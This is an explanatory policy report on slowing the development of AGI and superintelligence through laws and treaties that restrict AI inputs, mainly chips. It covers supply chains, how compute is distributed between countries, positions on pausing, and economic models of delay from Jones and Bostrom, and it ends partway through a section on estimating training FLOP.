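# How national law and international treaties could delay AGI by limiting what it is built from

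## What frontier AI is built from and who supplies it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Several large AI companies openly aim to build it, and then to build superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to delay both. They disagree about whether to slow frontier development, pause it for a time, or ban it until stated conditions hold. They usually propose restricting what AI is built from, above all the specialised chips it runs on.

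People use "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI at human level across all cognitive domains, which is slightly stricter than "nearly all". US officials in 2026 also say "super intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, and some journalists do the same. For example, Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* applies the term to Zhipu and Moonshot, which make ordinary chatbots. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

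Many people who build frontier models say they fear the result, but a company that stops alone loses its place to a rival without reducing the danger. Scher and colleagues call this a "collective action problem", and governments face it too. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI czar, as saying the US is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts".

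### The inputs

A frontier model needs algorithms, data, skilled people, electricity and compute, which means computing work or the hardware that does it. The compute used to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4 (2023) on a reported 25,000 newer ones, and it has since planned a machine with 400,000, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts chips and the time to run them at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies for which a breakdown exists.

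Algorithms are the methods developers use to design and train a model. Better algorithms reach a given capability with less compute. Researchers call this gain algorithmic efficiency, and it improves every year. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed it had cost $6 million to train. American companies were spending tens of millions at the time, according to 80,000 Hours.

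Good data can also make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4. It gets comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers pruned and curated its training data. Developers can get data from a competitor through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

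More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more and more of them stay there to work. AI also needs a lot of electricity. A single AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and by late 2025 AI data centres had a total power capacity comparable to the peak demand of New York state. According to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, China matches or beats the US in talent and energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips.

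### Training, inference and the FLOP

Training produces or improves a model. The developer runs data through a vast number of parameters, also called weights, and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the output. Pretraining comes first and uses a great deal of computing power to build the model's basic capabilities. Post-training then refines how the model handles particular tasks. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a job.

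Training and inference compete for the same hardware. Analysts measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (released in 2022) that would give the same performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier, and used about half of them for research and training and the rest to serve users.

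A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If it manages 40% of that in practice, its speed is 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that total by the speed gives 10^10 seconds, so one chip would need more than 300 years. A thousand chips would need 116 days, and ten thousand would need less than twelve. A compute threshold (a training size above which a rule applies) is normally a total in FLOP, because a rule that counted only chips would miss a small cluster that runs for a long time.

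Halving the precision of the numbers a chip works with roughly doubles its speed, so a FLOP figure means little unless the precision is given. Inference depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents can therefore understate how much AI work a stock of chips will do.

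### From lithography machine to data centre

Making an H100 chip depends first on Zeiss, a German company that is the only supplier of mirrors for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print with light, projecting a pattern onto a disc of silicon, and can draw features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them, and each weighs about 165 tons.

Nvidia, in California, designs the chip. According to IAPS, a cutting-edge design takes a year or longer and results in a set of files describing the chip's physical layout. Nvidia sends these files to TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chip. TSMC coats a 300-millimetre silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes the film to light in the chip's pattern, etches away the material that the film no longer covers, and washes off the remaining film. It repeats this process for each layer, over hundreds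 of steps.

TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. Chips designed by Nvidia account for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, and Google, Amazon and AMD design competing chips, but all four companies depend on TSMC to make them. TSMC is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are still in Taiwan.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to avoid idle time and is the most expensive component of the finished product. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the US make most of it. TSMC mounts the processor and the stacks of memory side by side in one package, using a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI judged that memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

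Manufacturers then put the packages on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks, which go to a data centre with heavy-duty power and cooling. An H100 cost $34,000 at release. Frontier projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips, so very few organisations can afford such a project.

China has a separate supply chain because export controls by the US and its allies deny it access to TSMC's best production and ASML's EUV machines. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, a state-backed manufacturer, makes the processors on a 7-nanometre-class process, several generations behind TSMC's best. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, that only 26% of SMIC's chips at this level work, against 90% at TSMC. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit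 China’s AI industry hard* reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has started to make a generation of HBM that the Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, and that only a fifth of the output is usable.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it gets no foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

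China's own supply chain can still equip a large data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but more than three times the number of chips used to train GPT-4, which were older and weaker than H100s. DeepSeek is reportedly also training its next flagship model on Ascend chips. China could keep making AI chips, though slowly and at great expense, even if Nvidia, TSMC and ASML all stopped selling tomorrow.

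### Why most proposals start with chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board sets out the standard argument that compute helps with verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps its promises. It reasons that frontier AI needs compute, large installations are hard to hide, only a handful of firms supply the chips, and chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold.

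By the same tests, the other inputs are hard to control. Skilled people change employers and countries, and they can take training methods with them in memory. Anyone with a few drives can copy a data set or a finished model. Electricity is physical, but every country generates it and everybody uses it, so a government that wanted to ration it for AI alone would first have to find the data centres, which would also reveal where the chips are.

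One weakness in the case for limiting chips is that many already exist. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, and developers were still training frontier models on a given chip for a median of 3.9 years after its release. If a party attempts a breakout, a secret or open advance beyond the agreed limit, a large stock of chips shortens the response window, which is the time the other parties have to act before the advance becomes decisive.

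Smugglers also get around limits on chips. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total compute. Companies can also rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. And because better algorithms do more with the same hardware, a fixed limit on compute gets weaker every year. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their treaty would restrict research as well as chips.

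### Who has the compute

Stanford HAI counted about 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Such totals quickly become outdated. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, more than a tenth of Stanford HAI's figure.

Estimates of national shares differ mostly because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of known AI supercomputers by location, and most people still repeat its figures. Epoch AI has since used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* instead covers who owns them.

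| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | AI supercomputer performance, by location | about 75% | about 15% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | compute supplied since 2022, by destination, including China's own chips | 72% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | compute by owner, without smuggled chips | 71% for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone | just over 5% |

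The October 2026 figures are the best ones for judging which governments could physically reach the chips. The American share of new supply also seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts it at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% for the first half of 2026. In the same data, China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, since its chips are weaker. Europe's share is very small. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion piece, puts the European Union's share at about 5% without citing a source.

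A chip's location is a poor guide to who uses it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that, as of November 2026, Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their compute abroad, and about a third of the compute they could use to train their most advanced models. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think-tank, estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. If that is right, more than two-fifths of China's compute comes through routes that the US government is trying to close. These differences also explain why one writer estimates that the US has seven times as much compute as China, while another, 80,000 Hours, estimates roughly sixteen times as much.

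By any of these measures, the US and Chinese governments matter far more than any others. About 82% of the compute supplied since 2022 is located in the US and China, and most of the rest comes from American-designed chips made at a plant in Taiwan.

### Limits on inputs and limits on deployment

A limit on inputs slows or prevents the development of a model. A government might cap the size of training runs, ration chips or forbid certain research. A limit on deployment applies only to the finished model, and governs whether the developer may release it, to whom and for what purposes.

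A law that forbids the public release of models above a certain level of capability would still let developers train them and use them in-house, including for automated AI research, in which AI systems develop other AI systems. The public would lose access to the most capable models, but AI would keep advancing. A cap on training would prevent the dangerous models from being built and let people keep the AI they already have, which is why Scher and colleagues propose one.

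Deployment limits also fail once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can then download and run it. Most of the leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. Limits on chips affect deployment as well as training, because a model needs chips to produce every answer. A government that restricts the supply of chips therefore also restricts how many copies of today's AI can run at once.

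## What a delay would buy and what it would cost

Before a government limits chips or training runs, it has to decide what it wants the extra time for, because the purpose determines how long the delay must last and who has to take part. A company that wants six weeks to secure its computers can pause on its own. But a government that wants to wait until somebody shows superintelligence to be safe may wait for decades, and it will need every other government with a large stock of chips to wait too.

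### Five positions on delay

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a ban with no fixed end. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, think superintelligence would almost certainly mean doom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom summarises their proposal in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) as a treaty of unlimited duration that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want humanity to build superintelligence after a very long wait. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is also the work of MIRI researchers.

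In autumn 2025 a much broader group called for a prohibition on superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building it. The group included leading AI scientists, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for prohibition in the magazine Persuasion on the grounds that nobody is close to a technical method for controlling systems far smarter than people. He thinks governments must act soon, because within a few years better algorithms and smaller chips could let developers build superintelligence with so few resources that nobody would notice.

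The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause to gain time and to convince China that the US is serious. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for stopping AI research and development as soon as possible. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and he offers the group's Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty as models. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, he would restart development as slowly as the US could manage without losing.

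Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, asked for less in June 2026, when it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark says in an AFP report carried by Channels TV that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. Employees of AI companies have also asked governments, in an open letter, to "pace" frontier development.

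By September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted AI companies to slow down, not just to have the option. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety. He still opposes a pause. In a second essay, on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

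The Institute for Progress would prepare to slow down without yet doing so. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm, especially if governments regulate badly. They also worry that a government with no plan would respond to a public backlash with something crude, such as a broad ban on new data centres. They accept only measures that meet five criteria:

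- The measure targets only development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks never arrive.
- It does not systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It creates no new regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

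If slowing down did become necessary, Fist and colleagues would first define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI.

Some people want no restraint at all. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Others object mainly to whoever would control the restraints. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of Amodei's second essay, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He adds that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will let those companies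 write the rules and keep others out.

### What the time would be for

The time would mainly go to research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Amodei calls current models a gold mine of insight into how AI goes wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, more testing, better day-to-day engineering discipline, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

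Amodei and Lifland disagree about how quickly this work will produce results, and that explains most of the difference between "a year or two" and "many years". Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI systems helping them. The US lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, so he concludes that the slowdown probably needs an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good choices can make the risks very small. Miotti cites Amodei's own estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares expect so little from present researchers that, according to Bostrom, they suggest genetically engineering much cleverer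 ones.

The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI and before they release it, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at an ordinary pace and little progress after that. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and pausing at the end. But a developer can only do that if it has a lead to give up, and he admits that any lead today amounts to a few months. A pause at the end would also come when rivals were closest and had the most to gain by cheating, which is a good reason to set up the means of pausing beforehand.

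Governments also need time, because legislators are slow and regulators can't judge what companies do without seeing it. Amodei wants each frontier company to give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, so that they can check its practices. Fist and colleagues want more expertise inside the government and faster work on verification. Anthropic thinks a real pause would require companies in several countries, above all the US and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could check. Nobody can run such a pause yet, so part of a short delay would go into making a longer one possible.

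Workers could use the time to retrain or change jobs. A cap on AI training would only partly protect them, though, because it would hold back future models but not stop employers from replacing people with existing ones. Fist and colleagues want existing AI to spread faster while companies slow down the riskiest research, but someone worried mainly about unemployment might want the opposite.

### What waiting costs

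Bostrom's case for speed starts from the number of people who die, about 170,000 every day or roughly 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, each year of delay would mean more people dying before the cure arrived. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A year's delay would at first lead to well below 62 million deaths, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Bostrom makes this point himself when discussing AI just short of AGI.

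Delay would also postpone economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers AI that raises growth in consumption per person from 2% a year to 10%, which Jones calls extraordinarily rapid. At those rates, a two-year delay would leave people about 15% poorer at every later date than they would have been without it. A smaller boost to growth would make the loss proportionally smaller.

Other dangers would continue during a delay. People could use existing AI to make biological weapons, or fight a war that better AI might have helped them avoid. A pause might also concentrate power. Bostrom worries that a government would exempt national security, which would move AI work from civilian companies into the armed forces, where there would be less public oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. A worldwide ban without such exemptions would need powerful institutions to enforce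 it, and these could push the world towards totalitarianism.

Bostrom also thinks a pause could last too long. Most of the people who decide when to end it will be neither very old nor very sick, so each time the end date arrives they may prefer to wait a little longer. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have done more good. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

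### The unused-chips argument

A pause on training doesn't stop factories from making chips. When the pause ends, developers have much more hardware than when it began, and can make in one step the progress they would otherwise have made gradually. People in the field call this accumulated capacity an overhang. Bostrom fears that the resulting jump would be riskier than steady progress, partly because the world would have had no chance to get used to the models in between.

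Growth rates from Epoch AI and the UN Scientific Advisory Board report allow a rough estimate of how much training compute could jump after a pause. The world's compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would be 6.8 times as large after a two-year pause. Frontier training runs have been growing about fourfold a year. If developers gave their largest run the same share of the world's chips as before the pause, that run could jump at once by more than 16 months' worth of normal growth. Improved algorithms would add to the jump. Companies would use the chips to run existing models during the pause, but they could switch them to training very quickly.

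This is a good objection to a pause that limits only training. It is much weaker if governments also limit chip production and research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose. Governments could also raise the cap in steps when the pause ends, though they would have to keep enforcing it. Companies would probably order fewer chips if they expected a long pause. Even in the example, the world gets two years of safety research before the jump. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much safer that research makes the next model.

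### Growth against extinction: Jones's model

In a 2024 paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. The figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

In his simpler model, society runs a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year the AI raises consumption at a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everybody. Jones shows that society should carry on until

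v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. The argument is that another year of AI brings a gain of g and a loss of δ × v, both measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to consumption, so v rises, and at some point the loss outweighs the gain.

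If g is 10% and δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should switch the AI off immediately. This small change in δ reverses the answer, and nobody knows the true value of δ. Jones says he made up both values.

The time v takes to reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If γ is 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption must then grow about 55-fold (e^4) to raise v by the necessary 4 points, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. In that case v reaches 10 when c is 1.57, after only 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 4%.

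Jones's richer model makes the risk a single gamble. When society adopts the AI, everyone dies with probability δ. If they survive, they get faster growth for good and perhaps longer lives. For γ = 2, and with future welfare discounted at 1% a year, total welfare is proportional to

W = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate. Without AI, m is 1% and g is 2%, so W is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI and growth of 10%, W is 341.7. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, which means a risk below 4.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, W rises to 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

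The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction for other cases. In the last two columns, AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth hardly changes how much risk is worth taking, because there is a limit to how much good money can do anyone. Longer lives change it a great deal because, as Jones puts it, extinction and ordinary death are "in the same units". Economists usually assume γ is above 1, so the case for taking a large risk depends much more on medicine than on growth.

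Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too.

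That 91% comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever, so it is a weaker argument for haste than it looks. A society that waits ten years and then succeeds still gives longer lives to nearly all future generations. Jones notes that safety work might make delay worthwhile but leaves it out of the model. Houlden (2024) extended the model to cover pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of pause decisions. With the code corrected, a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

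### The best date to launch: Bostrom's model

Bostrom models a delay by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He counts only people who are already alive, who have 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, everyone permanently gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises their average life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. That is true for any risk below 97%.

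When waiting is possible, the answer depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. Let m0 be the present death rate (1/40 a year), m1 the death rate after success (1/1,400), p0 the risk of launching today and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Put more simply, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r) and then launch. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of 18.6%. Starting from 50%, it takes 9.4 years to get there. Starting from 5%, they should launch at once.

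When progress in reducing the risk is slow, people should launch at a higher level of risk, because waiting lowers it so little. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at any risk below 69%. When progress is very fast, the wait is short because the work is soon done. Waits are longest when progress is neither very slow nor very fast.

The next table uses figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to show how the wait changes as Bostrom varies his other assumptions one after another, with the starting risk at 50%.

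| Assumptions | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | launch at once |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | launch at once |
| The same, and people are somewhat averse to risk | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

None of these changes moves the answer in the left-hand column by more than a few years, but the assumption about ageing matters much more. Bostrom also considers a case where success adds only 20 years of life, and says people should then refuse an immediate launch at any risk above 33%. In the table's first row, putting that figure into his timing formula lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 19.5, and replaces an immediate launch with a wait of 74 years. So his case for hurrying depends heavily on superintelligence defeating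 ageing, and also on nothing else doing so first. He says a wait of 50 years might make sense if people could foresee other medical research reducing age-related decline by 90%, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

Bostrom's other crucial choice is to leave future generations out of the model. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, and he argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could in theory be worthwhile for their sake if it made extinction less likely. He now says that other important factors would have to be considered before anyone could say which date is best overall, and he declines to draw policy conclusions from the model. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

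Bostrom's last refinement may be the most useful to a government. Because nobody knows the starting risk, he adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Developers then do better with a rule than with a fixed date. The rule is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. It only works if someone has the power to delay a launch after a bad result and is willing to use it.

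### What companies paused in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small number of vetted organisations because the model was so good at cyberattacks. It later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5. According to Miotti, the Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them. These steps restricted the use of finished models but did not stop anyone from training the next one.

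Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. At the end of November, both the pretraining and the releases were still on hold.

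Meanwhile, as Freedom Bunker points out, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is probably true for one company acting alone, but six weeks is very little for the world because the other companies carry on.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during the wait. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every company, with an agency able to extend the period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that dangerous AI might be six generations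 of models away once AI can build its own successors. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. The delay would be shorter if companies did other work during the waits, and even 18 months would be too short for someone like Lifland, who thinks the job needs many years.

### What the public wants

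In an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

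Opinion seems to have been steady through the year. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about the right pace and 2% too slowly, with 16% unsure. The parties may have moved apart, though. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the autumn AP-NORC poll, the figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans. Trump came out against a slowdown between the two polls, which might explain the change, but the pollsters also asked different questions, so the widening may not be real.

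CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and far more wanted to slow it down. Most also thought the US needs to develop AI faster than China does. Many Americans therefore want AI to slow down and their country to stay ahead, but an American slowdown can achieve both only if China slows down too or remains far enough behind.

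## Choosing what to limit and where to set the limit

A government that wants to slow AI down needs a rule that officials can apply, so it has to pick something to measure and set a limit on it. Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, so every proposed limit is partly a guess.

### What a rule can measure

| Limit on | How officials would measure it | What it catches | What it misses |
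|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total FLOP, from the developer's plans and records | Large runs, before they start | Capable models from small runs |
| Chips in one place | Combined speed, memory and network links | The hardware for a large run, whatever its owner claims to use it for | Work spread over many small sites |
| Chip output | Total performance of the chips that factories ship | Growth in the world's compute | Chips already in use |
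| Capability | Scores on tests of a model | Dangerous models, however developers made them | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
| Automated AI research | AI's share of research work, and tests on research tasks | Rapid progress inside a company, before any release | Research that a company hides or describes misleadingly |
| Size of developer | Revenue or research spending | The richest companies | Small teams and new companies |

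Most proposals start with training compute. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it roughly tracks performance, though with what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls "occasional surprising leaps". The AI researcher Sara Hooker thinks the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to base limits on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

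Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and testing it afterwards may be too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to other governments that no copies remain. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte.

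A capability limit also needs a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the values that best fitted

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. A single number hides some real differences, though. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its own capability index and revised the method in November 2026, so a law that set a limit in index points would have to name a version.

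A threshold for automated AI research is aimed at AI that speeds up its own development. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, explains that if AI systems that write better AI software set off a feedback loop, AI could become extremely powerful on existing hardware, and limits on chips wouldn't prevent it. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill introduced in June 2026, has wording that could serve as a threshold. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require reports on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Somebody would still have to decide how much acceleration is material. Officials would also need to know how much research AI does inside each company. Companies now disclose little of this, and only voluntarily.

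Outsiders could instead watch the capability scale for a sudden change of pace. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, which is far too often for a rule that would halt a company's work.

A cap on chip output has to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

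A developer's size is the easiest thing to check, since companies already keep accounts, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are. DeepSeek's success suggests that a small budget can be enough to build a capable model, and modifying somebody else's model can cost even less. Company size is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding who should file reports, but a bad one for deciding which models to ban.

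### Counting the operations

For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, a rule of thumb gives the compute used in training:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

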